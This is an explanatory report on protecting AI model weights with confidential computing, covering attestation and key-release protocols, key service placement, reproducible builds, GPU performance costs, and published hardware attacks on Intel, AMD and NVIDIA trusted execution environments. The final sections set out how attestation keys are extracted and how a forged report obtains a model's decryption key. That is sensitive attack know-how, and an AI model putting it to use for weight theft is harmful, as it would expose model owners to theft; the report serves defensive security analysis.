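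Those links matter because large models need many GPUs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 do not encrypt NVLink traffic. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that H100s at first had to send data through the host computer to exchange it securely. NVIDIA later added a mode that puts eight GPUs and the four switches between them into one confidential virtual machine. The attestation then covers the switches as well as the GPUs, but NVLink traffic is still unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* extends the protection to a whole rack with the newer Vera Rubin system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the links between accelerators, so an owner whose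 model spans several machines has to protect those links separately.

### One launch, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud company's server. It has encrypted the weights W with a data key k, stored the ciphertext C in the cloud, and given a key broker the means to unwrap k. The broker also holds a policy listing the measurements of approved programs. The steps below combine a design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the single-use challenge used in several later systems.

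1. The operator starts the approved loader in a TEE, and the processor measures it. This does not stop the operator from starting a doctored loader, but a doctored loader will have a different measurement and will fail at step 6.

2. The loader fetches C from storage. All its traffic passes through the host computer, so the operator can copy C, delay it or damage it. The copy is useless to him without k, and the tags that AES-GCM adds to each chunk reveal any damage once decryption starts.

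3. The broker sends the loader a random number n, which it will accept only once. This challenge prevents replay, in which an attacker records a valid attestation and sends it again months later, perhaps after breaking into the machine that produced it.

4. The loader generates a temporary key pair inside the TEE, with a public key p and a private key s. Because s never leaves the TEE, the operator cannot read a message encrypted with p even though he carries it.

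5. The processor signs a report R = (m, n, p), where m is the measurement. The GPU signs a report of its own, covering its firmware and its mode. Including p in the signed report prevents the operator from swapping in a public key of his own on the way to the broker.

6. The broker checks the evidence. A chain of certificates must lead from the signature to the manufacturer, which rules out an imitation TEE written in software. None of the certificates may be on the manufacturer's list of revoked ones, which rules out chips with a known compromise. The report must contain the current n, and m must be on the approved list. The broker must also reject any TEE that is running in debug mode, since an administrator could read its memory.

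7. The broker unwraps k and returns E(p, k), the data key encrypted with the temporary public key. Anyone who intercepts it lacks s and can do nothing with it.

8. The loader recovers k, decrypts C to obtain W, and passes the weights to the GPU under the session keys. The owner's model is now running on a machine whose operator has seen only ciphertext.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. If a broker accepted the public key in a separate, unsigned message, an attacker could request the model, pass the broker's challenge to an honest TEE elsewhere, and return that TEE's valid report with his own public key. The broker would then encrypt k for the attacker. When the report contains p, the broker encrypts k for the honest TEE instead, so the attacker can't decrypt it.

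The loader must also verify the broker's identity. Otherwise, an attacker on the host can pose as the broker and might, for example, supply their own key along with a tampered-with model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call interception of the traffic between the loader and the broker "potentially devastating".

In this sequence the weights are briefly unencrypted in the processor's TEE before they reach the GPU, so both chips must be secure. Gu and colleagues point out that a compromised virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection, because it handles the weights first and fully controls the GPU's configuration. The broker should therefore check evidence from both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual pair, an Intel TDX report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the GPU. If the broker checks only the processor's report,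 it relies on the approved loader to check the GPU. An accelerator could in principle fetch k directly and decrypt the weights itself. The programs on the processor would then pass along ciphertext and would not need a TEE.

NVIDIA also runs an online service that checks GPU reports. A site without an internet connection can check them locally, but NVIDIA warns that the site's revocation data may be out of date. A classified network like Venado's would face this problem and could import updated revocation lists by hand.

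### Where to keep the key service

The eight steps depend for their security on the policy in step 6 and the people who can change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service that holds the key.

The most convenient option is the cloud company's own key management service, in the model owner's account. It may already be able to check the company's TEEs, so the owner only has to write the policy. The danger is that an attacker could hijack an administrator's account, as in the earlier example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which is set at Amazon. Even if the original policy releases the key only to a TEE with measurement m, the attacker can add a line that also releases it to himself, and then he can get the key without starting a TEE or breaking into one. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore in effect read the model, though a list of access rights may not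 make this obvious. The cloud company's own staff are a further problem, because they run the service and might bypass its policies, and the owner started using a TEE to avoid having to trust them.

A second option is for the owner to run a key service on its own server, perhaps with a different cloud company. This stops an attacker who has only the cloud account from changing the key service's policy, but someone who broke into the owner's server could still change it, or just take the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that this option eliminates the risk of malicious policy edits therefore seems too strong. The owner also has to store keys safely, secure a connection over the internet, and write code that validates attestations correctly. A mistake in that code may be worse than having no TEE, because the owner will wrongly think that only approved hardware can get the key.

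In the third arrangement, the key service runs inside the TEE. The key is created there and never leaves, so administrators have no policy to edit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, as effectively requiring this arrangement. Its drawback is that some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own, so the key is lost when the machine restarts, and engineers have to keep a TEE running continuously to hold it. After a power cut, the owner would need another copy of the weights to start again, and that copy needs protection too.

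Several newer designs mix these options. In *EnclaveX* (2026), the key service runs in a separate TEE from the model. The user checks the key service's attestation before giving it the policy and the secrets. The key service later examines the reports of the virtual machine and its GPUs, and records that virtual machine as attested so that a second copy cannot claim the same identity. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters, puts an attested broker in front of the owner's existing key store. The broker checks the program and forwards approved requests, so the owner doesn't have to move its keys into a new system. The broker's rules refer to the program's measurement rather than to a particular machine, so the cluster can move work freely between machines.

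Another option is to split the key among several services. *EigenAI* (2026) does this with the private key that protects users' questions and answers, and suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which would also work for a model's data key. For example, if the secret is 7, it can be the height at which a line such as y = 7 + 4x crosses the vertical axis. Three services receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime.) Each service releases its share only to a TEE with a valid attestation, so an attacker who edits one service's policy gets only one share, which is useless alone. But the TEE assembles the whole key in its memory, so splitting the key doesn't protect it from someone who can read that memory.

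Owners can also limit the damage by logging every decryption. For particularly dangerous models, they can keep the key service offline except when an approved machine is starting up, so requests at any other time fail.

### Why the loader must be open and reproducible

An attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. Imran Siddique of the company OPAQUE notes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that if an approved loader has a function for exporting weights, it will still have that function inside a TEE. Someone therefore has to check the loader's code for leaks of both the weights and the user's questions before its measurement goes on the approved list.

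Reading the source code is still not enough, because the TEE measures the compiled program, and whoever compiles it could add something that is not in the source. If the model owner compiles it, the cloud company and the user have to trust the result. If the cloud company compiles it, the model owner has to trust the result. An outsider who breaks into the build machine can also add code that copies the weights as soon as the loader decrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk by Aumasson and Merino that showed that tools for building Intel SGX programs came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with access to the network could have replaced them.

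A reproducible build, in which the same source always compiles to exactly the same file, without differences such as the date, solves most of this problem. One party publishes the compiled loader, and the others compile the source themselves and compare the fingerprints of the two files. If the fingerprints match, everyone knows which source code the measurement in the attestation corresponds to. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into an image for the TEE. Where that is impossible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, which is slower and less certain.

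Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs, which leaves less to audit. A flaw in any of these libraries, or in the kernel, endangers the weights just as a flaw in the loader would.

NVIDIA has published its kernel driver and some attestation tools, but most of its other software, including the GPU's firmware, is closed. To find out what the H100's security processors do, Gu and colleagues had to intercept messages between the driver and the chip and compare them with NVIDIA's patents. They still could not tell for certain which of two processors performs the attestation, though they argue that this makes no difference to security because both are inside the trusted boundary. A model owner can check that NVIDIA signed the firmware running on the GPU, but has no source code to compile and compare with it. The owner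 therefore has to trust NVIDIA and rely on outside researchers to find flaws.

### Retired programs and released keys

Suppose engineers discover a flaw in version 1 of the loader and replace it with version 2. Real hardware will still sign valid attestations for version 1. If version 1's measurement is still on the approved list, an attacker can start that version, obtain the key in the normal way and then use the flaw to read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Deleting the old measurement from the list prevents it. This is simple but easy to forget, particularly when engineers keep the old version available in case the new one fails. The same applies to old GPU firmware with known flaws.

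This kind of revocation blocks only future requests, because the broker cannot take back a key once a TEE has it. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a server that passed the check in January may still be running the model in June, even though the broker would now refuse a new request from it.

A model's owner can make a customer's permission to run it temporary. If the loader must renew permission every hour, or else stop answering requests and erase both the key and the unencrypted weights in the GPU's memory, the owner can end access within an hour by refusing the next renewal. The customer cannot keep access by disconnecting the machine from the network, because permission expires without a renewal. The loader has to erase the weights as well as the key because a loaded model can run without the key. It also needs a clock that the customer cannot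 slow down.

Temporary permission works only while the loader enforces the deadline. An attacker who controls the inside of the TEE can ignore the deadline, and if he has already copied the data key k, he can decrypt any copy of the ciphertext C at any time. The owner can encrypt the next version of the model with a new key, but the old key will always decrypt the old ciphertext. Renewal is therefore a good way to enforce a contract with a customer whose hardware is working properly, but it doesn't help much after a theft.

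### The Weight Custody Manifest

Most of these arrangements are specific to one company or cloud. In September 2026 OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft open standard for the conditions under which a model's key may be released. OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells a platform for running AI in TEEs (OPAQUE, 2026). Siddique, OPAQUE's Chief Platform Officer, wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's account of the standard. He describes the aim as protecting "the model from the customer", whereas earlier products protected the customer's data.

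The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the policy for unlocking them, including the approved measurements and the kinds of hardware evidence required. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign it. The broker holds a fixed reference to the agreed manifest and does not accept one from whoever is asking for the key, since an attacker could otherwise write and sign a lenient policy. This should make it harder to change the policy unnoticed than in the Amazon example, provided the attacker cannot also change the broker's reference. The key exchange follows the steps above, with a single-use challenge and a temporary key tied to the attestation. Under the standard, permission must also be renewed, and a program whose permission lapses must stop serving and wipe its key. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program does not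 prove that the key is gone from memory.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The company also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which is the kind of reproducibility auditors need.

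The public can run a simpler demonstration, which puts the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process and uses made-up attestations and a placeholder instead of a real key. In Siddique's run, the broker correctly released the placeholder to a program with the approved measurement and refused it to one with a different measurement. The run did not use a TEE or load any weights.

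The 91 public tests, all of which pass, have the same limit. They cover manifest signatures, key-release decisions, custody while the model is running, and the lineage of models derived from other models. They use artificial certificates instead of ones from real manufacturers, and they skip the cryptographic checking of GPU evidence, which is half of what the broker must verify for a large language model. The Agentic AI Foundation article calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification. The tests are useful to another company that wants to write a compatible broker, but a builder has to test a particular server to find out whether it protects the weights.

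No test of the protocol can protect against a stolen attestation key. If an attacker extracts the signing key from a genuine chip, he can sign a report with any measurement, and the broker will not detect the forgery. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE refers readers to research on such physical attacks but does not claim to have solved the problem.

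## What does running a protected model cost, and who does it?

Even if the hardware keeps the model secure, a developer has to decide whether the protection is worth the loss of speed. In published tests on recent NVIDIA chips, serving a model inside a TEE reduced the number of tokens produced per second by almost nothing in some cases and by nearly 40% in others. Much of that variation comes from the software around the model, which engineers can fix. Homomorphic encryption, which runs the model without decrypting its weights, is far slower.

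### Measured losses

Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid, of the vendor Confidential.ai, report some of the lowest losses in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each workload with and without confidential mode on one server with eight B200 GPUs, changing only that mode and the type of virtual machine. With well-configured software, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on all eight. These figures are medians of five runs in each mode. Most others in the paper are less reliable because they come from single runs, and they can be off by about two percentage points. Poor configurations lost 30 to 40%.

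Training slowed down more. Each training step took 11 to 13% longer in the main tests, which the paper summarises as a slowdown of 10 to 13%. Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers, a common way to save time, took 24% longer per step.

Two sets of measurements on the older Hopper chips come from people who don't sell the protection. One is in the academic study *Confidential LLM Inference*, and the other is in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla's Anonym. The other Blackwell figures come from NVIDIA and from *The Serialized Bridge*, by Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala, which is also a vendor.

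| Measurement | GPU | Throughput lost when serving |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% and 17.5% (two models) |
| Yin and Wang | B300, RTX Pro 6000 | 13–27% before their fixes |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5%, with patched software |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% well configured, 30–40% poorly |

Wang and colleagues report slowdowns of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the loss by the slower, protected speed. Their larger model fell from 993.8 to 820.3 tokens a second, which is a loss of 17.5% relative to the unprotected speed. The 21.1% is how much extra hardware an operator would need to serve the same traffic. They advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity at first. They ran their tests with Secure Boot off, so they measured the speed of the confidential mode and not of a fully secured server.

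### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplies large matrices at 99.8% of its normal rate. Their explanation, which contradicts *Confidential LLM Inference*, is that the GPU protects its memory with a firewall instead of encrypting it.

The delays come from communication, starting with the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. To produce one token for each user, the processor submits a long series of small programs for the GPU to run. In confidential mode these commands cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission without protection and 15.7 with it, or about 12 microseconds extra. They then tested a 9-billion-parameter model with eight requests at a time, using vLLM, a popular serving program that made about 185 submissions per step:

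185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The step actually grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, almost exactly the predicted increase, and throughput fell by a third.

Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole series once as a "CUDA graph" and replaying it with a single command. In an artificial test with 181 submissions per step, protection increased the time per step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 when everything was in one graph. The first increase is about 20 microseconds per submission, not 12, and the researchers measured 31 on a group of eight GPUs. They advise treating 12 as a minimum.

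Larger batches also reduce the penalty, because one set of commands then serves more users. This fits the results in *Confidential LLM Inference* and the H200 results in *EnclaveX*, where the penalty shrank as batches and inputs grew.

A second delay comes from copying each finished token from the GPU back to the processor. Serving software normally does this while the GPU starts on the next token, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the processor, so the GPU sits idle. On an unpatched version of SGLang, another serving program, this delay reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's throughput by 34 to 39%. Moving the copy to a separate thread cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

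Yin and Wang independently found the same bottleneck. Switching off the overlap with one setting recovered 57% of their loss. Using a separate thread recovered up to 92%, but they had to return the B300 before they could repeat that test. According to Asad and Grunseid, the fix was not yet standard in serving software in June 2026. A developer with its own engineers can probably get close to the low figures, but a hospital that installs the standard software may well lose 15% or more.

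Software can't remove the slowdown caused by encrypting traffic between GPUs. When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers often divide each layer among several, which must combine their results after every layer. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of the links between GPUs by about 10 to 18%. Performance suffers most when the GPUs process a long prompt and generate a short reply. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the performance loss was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens but about 1% for replies of 2,048. Dividing the model among fewer GPUs reduces the traffic, so four GPUs lost less performance than eight.

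Training involves constant traffic of this kind, and protected training was close to impractical on earlier chips. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training steps on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown to about three times. The 10 to 13% overhead on Blackwell is a very large improvement.

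None of these studies tests a model spread over several servers, as the largest models may be. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices securely to a TEE, should eventually restore direct transfers, but their system did not yet support it.

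### Loading a terabyte

Weights cross the encrypted connection from processor to GPU once, when the model loads. Suppose a one-terabyte model is divided equally among eight GPUs, each receiving data at about 10 gigabytes a second:

1,000 GB ÷ 8 = 125 GB per GPU

125 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 12.5 seconds

Asad and Grunseid measured the 10 gigabytes a second on one GPU and did not test eight loading at once. Elsewhere in the paper they give a rate of 3.5 gigabytes a second, at which loading would take 36 seconds. Over an unprotected connection, at 51.6 gigabytes a second, it would take about 2.4 seconds. To load eight GPUs at 10 gigabytes a second each, the server's storage must supply 80 gigabytes a second, so on many machines the disks or the network will limit the loading speed.

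A badly suited loader matters much more than any of this. In Yin and Wang's tests, the default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. A loader that opened several encrypted channels and reused them took 8.4 seconds. A five-minute delay matters little for a service that then runs for weeks, but it is serious for an operator who swaps models in and out as demand changes.

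### Which chips support it

In early 2026, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the Substack writer elsiejang1, reviewed the public documentation of the main AI accelerators and found that only NVIDIA's appeared to have their own TEE. The table adds the chip OpenAI designed with Broadcom, based on OpenAI's 2026 announcement.

| Accelerator | Protection in the public documentation |
|---|---|
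| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | TEE on the GPU, with attestation |
| AMD Instinct | Encrypted link to a TEE on the processor, none on the GPU |
| Google TPU (seventh generation) | Root of trust and secure boot, no TEE on the chip |
| Amazon Trainium | Isolation and attestation by Amazon's Nitro system, no TEE on the chip |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | The announcement does not mention any |

Like the TPU and Trainium, the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, so the survey's objection to those two chips applies to it as well. It is more useful to compare chips by whether they can shut out the machine's operator and prove it with a signed report, called an attestation. Even NVIDIA's support is incomplete by this test. Yin and Wang found that a customer renting part of a B300 server could not verify the software that controls the links between its GPUs, because that software runs on the host and the attestation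 doesn't cover it.

Large developers use several of these chips. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, according to elsiejang1. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that the company's computing would include Jalapeño, NVIDIA and AMD chips (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). Every server that runs a model needs some or all of its weights, and a thief can choose which servers to attack. If a developer runs the same model on 90,000 protected chips and 10,000 unprotected ones, the thief will attack the unprotected ones.

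The developer can configure its key broker to withhold keys from unprotected chips, but then it can't use those chips to run that model. Losing that capacity is easier to accept for an especially dangerous model with few users than for the model behind a popular chatbot. A chip without a TEE may still have some protection. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, can check the software before releasing a key, but the model owner then has to trust Amazon's isolation, whereas an NVIDIA customer could rely more on the chip.

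### Services that hide the user's data

The best-known services built on TEEs protect users' questions. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Meta's Private Processing does the same for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute followed in November 2025. All three are in use, and in each, one company owns the model, runs the service, and promises that even its own staff can't read what users send.

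Outsiders have checked these promises only in part. As of late 2025, Apple had published some of the security-critical source code and a research environment for testing it, but nobody outside could rebuild all the software and confirm that it matched what Apple was running. Meta commissioned detailed audits. In one, the security firm Trail of Bits found that a malicious server could identify particular users by giving them different encryption keys, and it rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem. Google released a summary of an audit by NCC Group but no source code. Its service runs on TPUs, although a Google representative had told a workshop the month before that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Google may be isolating the TPUs by other means but has published little about how.

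Smaller companies sell similar protection to businesses. GitLab lets customers send their source code to models that Privatemode runs inside confidential hardware, so that neither Privatemode nor its cloud provider should be able to read it (GitLab, 2026). *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports a similar claim by the Canadian developer Cohere, which plans to publish the software that serves the model so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype for H100s. The prototype's checks and secure channel add less than 10% to the GPU's time per request, on top of the overhead of the confidential mode.

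A service of this kind can also protect encrypted weights from an intruder, but it protects them less well from the developer's own staff, because they decide which programs to approve. Users can refuse to send their questions to a program that isn't on a public list, but no one outside the developer can withhold the weights from such a program.

### Models that run on a customer's machines

Hiding weights from a customer who owns the hardware is a newer business, with less public evidence about it. In April 2025, Google announced that organisations could run Gemini, its closed model, in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, using Blackwell servers with confidential computing. That August, it made a version for sites without an internet connection generally available. Weights are harder to protect at such a site because the customer can handle the hardware for years and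 Google can't cut off access remotely. A product announcement doesn't show how well the protection would hold up under those conditions.

Other developers can build something similar by following NVIDIA's reference architecture, published in March 2026, which describes how to run proprietary models on a customer's premises with a key broker. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is at an earlier stage, and Help Net Security describes it as a developer preview. There seems to be demand for such systems, since Help Net Security also reports that customers are asking AI laboratories to run valuable models on infrastructure the customers control, including clouds kept within one country.

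### What OpenAI proposed and what developers say they run

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024), OpenAI asked the industry for stronger protection than most of these products offer. It proposed that GPUs should prove they are genuine and that weights should stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. Each GPU would also have its own cryptographic identity, so a developer could encrypt weights for a particular GPU or group of GPUs. A copy of the encrypted weights would then be useless on any other GPU, even one of the same type.

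NVIDIA's chips can prove their identity, but in the usual launch sequence the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the weights before the GPU receives them. Under the full proposal, only the GPU would decrypt them. OpenAI called confidential computing for GPUs "still nascent" and warned that it would probably have flaws, as the CPU versions did.

OpenAI has since said little about how much of this it has built. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024) summarises an account from the following month, which describes access controls, secure networking and several layers of protection for weights. In 2025 the company advertised for a hardware engineer to join a team working on secure enclaves and "GPU confidential computation", according to a reposted copy of OpenAI's *Hardware Security Engineer*. The advertisement shows that OpenAI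 intended to use the technology and may have begun work on it. In *OpenAI for Countries*, its statement on deployments abroad, OpenAI lists "hardware-backed security" and strong cryptographic safeguards among its protections. These terms could cover anything from a key in a tamper-resistant module to the whole 2024 proposal.

OpenAI could build the security features it asked for into its own chip, Jalapeño. The June 2026 announcement focuses on speed and energy use, and OpenAI planned a first deployment by the end of the year. The announcement leaves out security features, but this does not show that the chip lacks them.

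Anthropic has published more about the engineering in its design guide with Pattern Labs, which explains how to build a confidential system but does not say that Claude runs on one. The guide includes a fallback for accelerators without their own TEE, in which a TEE on the CPU controls the connection to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that this fallback is not fully secure. If Anthropic runs the same Claude model on all three kinds of chip it uses, the copies on Trainium and TPUs probably depend on something like this fallback, or on Amazon's and Google's own isolation.

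## How have attackers broken the hardware protection?

A key broker gives a model's key to any approved program that presents a valid report signed by a genuine chip. In autumn 2025, two groups of academic researchers extracted the chips' signing keys from Intel servers, using homemade devices that cost $1,000 or less. They exploited the way server processors encrypt their memory, without breaking any cipher.

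### Why encrypted memory leaks

A server's processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules that plug into slots. When a TEE is running, the processor encrypts what it writes to these modules. Someone who opens the server can place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot and watch the traffic, but will see only ciphertext.

The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that current server TEEs encrypt each block of memory using only a key and the block's physical address:

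C = E(K, a, P)

where K is the memory key, a is the address and P is the data. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. AES-GCM avoids this with a nonce, but a processor would have to store a nonce for every block of memory and fetch it on every read.

Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at a certain address. An attacker sees one ciphertext there on Monday, a different one on Tuesday, and Monday's again on Wednesday. If he learns from another source that Monday's value was "yes", he knows all three values without the key.

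This method works only for data with few possible values. A 16-byte block holds eight weights at two bytes each, or up to 2^128 combinations, so an attacker can't list them all to recover a model from the memory traffic. Cryptographic keys are more vulnerable because programs often process them in small pieces. To sign a message, a program chooses a secret random number t and may handle it four bits at a time, using each piece to select one of 16 entries in a table. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertexts of the 16 entries can tell which one the program picked, and after 64 pieces knows all 256 bits of t.

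The number t reveals the signing key. In the common elliptic-curve scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, r and v, that satisfy

v × t = h + r × d

where h is the fingerprint of the message, d is the private key, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number q. Everyone can see r, v, h and q. With q = 17, r = 2, v = 16 and h = 4, an attacker who learns that t = 3 computes d = (16 × 3 − 4) ÷ 2 = 22, which leaves 5 after division by 17. The private key is 5, and a single signature was enough to find it.

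### TEE.fail and three related attacks

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) used this weakness against Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, both with DDR5, the newest type of server memory. Intel's notice about the attack, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as well. The researchers built their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. That earlier attack observed which addresses a program used but not what it stored there.

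The attacker needs to open the server and also control its operating system, which lets him steer the secret data to the module he is watching. A remote intruder might take control of the operating system but can't open the server, while the machine's operator can do both.

The researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend, from an Intel machine with Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". With this key they could sign any report on any computer, without a TEE.

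AMD's newest processors hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, which could read it in earlier attacks. They don't hide it from an interposer, which the researchers used to extract signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine.

The attackers took a genuine NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer, combined it with a forged Intel report, and presented both as their own. This did not require extracting anything from an NVIDIA GPU. Two applications built on Phala's software accepted the evidence, although the workloads ran with no protection. NVIDIA's scheme relies on the processor's TEE to confirm the link between a GPU and the machine using it, so a forged processor report makes the GPU report worthless too.

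Three earlier attacks also target the memory. One of them, WireTap, mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity, according to the WireTap researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

| Attack | Memory | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Modules whose recorded size an attacker can change | Access to the module and about $10 of equipment | Access to memory protected by AMD SEV-SNP |
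| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active interposer costing under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory, an extracted Intel key, forged AMD reports |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Passive interposer and a logic analyser, up to about $1,000 | Extracted SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Passive interposer costing under $1,000 and control of the operating system | Forged SGX and TDX reports, misused NVIDIA reports, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

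BadRAM and Battering RAM rely on aliasing, which makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory. In BadRAM, the attacker changes the size recorded on the memory module to twice its real size. The processor guards the real address but not the duplicate. A check for duplicates at start-up can catch this, but Battering RAM's interposer creates them only after the check. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) say they could read and write any data in SGX memory and plant lasting backdoors in AMD's protected virtual machines.

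### The attacks of 2026

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin forged attestations for an AMD Milan processor without opening the server. Milan is the third generation of AMD's EPYC processors and the first to support SEV-SNP.

Each of these chips contains a secret seed S, fixed at manufacture. In simplified form, the chip produces the signing key for firmware version v by applying a hash function 255 − v times to S. Version 4 gets a value hashed 251 times, and version 3 gets one hashed 252 times. Firmware that has version 4's value can compute version 3's by hashing once more, but it can't compute version 5's because that would require reversing the hash. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore not be able to sign as new firmware.

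Shen and Qin extracted the seed S itself, so they could compute the key for every version, including those AMD has yet to release. They needed full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which many servers allow through their remote management controller. They loaded an old version, exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, and reached the fuses that store the seed. AMD had blocked software from reading those fuses but not from writing to them. Writing to a fuse changes a 0 to a 1 but leaves a 1 unchanged, so they could learn each bit of the seed by writing to its fuse and checking whether the chip's key changed.

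AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. But that flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, and updating the firmware doesn't help once an attacker has the seed. A broker cannot distinguish a cracked Milan chip from an intact one, so the owner of a valuable model should probably stop accepting reports from Milan chips. Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on that generation.

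Two other software attacks from 2026 are Fabricked, which redirects data inside AMD processors during start-up to bypass SEV-SNP, and StackWarp, which exploits a timing fault to corrupt or take over a protected program. AMD has issued updates against attacks of this kind. These help because the attacks, unlike the seed extraction, don't give the attacker a permanent secret.

*GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing nearby cells. By corrupting the tables that control access to an NVIDIA GPU's memory, the researchers could tamper with AI models and steal cryptographic keys, and then gain control of the host processor. They demonstrated the bit flips and the full attack on one GPU. The result is a warning about GPU memory in general, but the researchers did not demonstrate a break of NVIDIA's confidential mode.

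### How a forged report gets the weights

Suppose a thief has copied an encrypted model from a cloud company's storage. He buys a server of an approved type, extracts its attestation key, and writes an ordinary program that requests the model's key from the broker.

The exchange follows the normal launch sequence, except that the thief takes the loader's place. He looks up the measurement of the approved loader, which is public because the owner publishes the source code. He then uses the stolen attestation key to sign a report containing that measurement, the broker's challenge and his own public key, and adds a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere.

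Every check succeeds, because the chip is genuine and nobody has revoked it. The broker sends the thief the data key k, which he uses to decrypt C.

AES-256 and the broker both work as designed throughout the attack, and the broker's log shows a normal launch. Intel can revoke the chip's certificate only after someone discovers which chip the thief used, and by then he has the weights.

A thief with access to a machine running the model doesn't need to forge a report. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain whose computers share a master key inside SGX. They read one computer's private key from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. A model loader has a similar private key in its memory when it receives k. An attacker who extracted that key could decrypt the broker's message, although he might have only one launch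 in which to do so.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not dispute these results, but say that TEEs were never meant to withstand such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel gave the same answer to TEE.fail. In its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering, when the attacker has physical access. It adds that a 2021 publication already described these limits.

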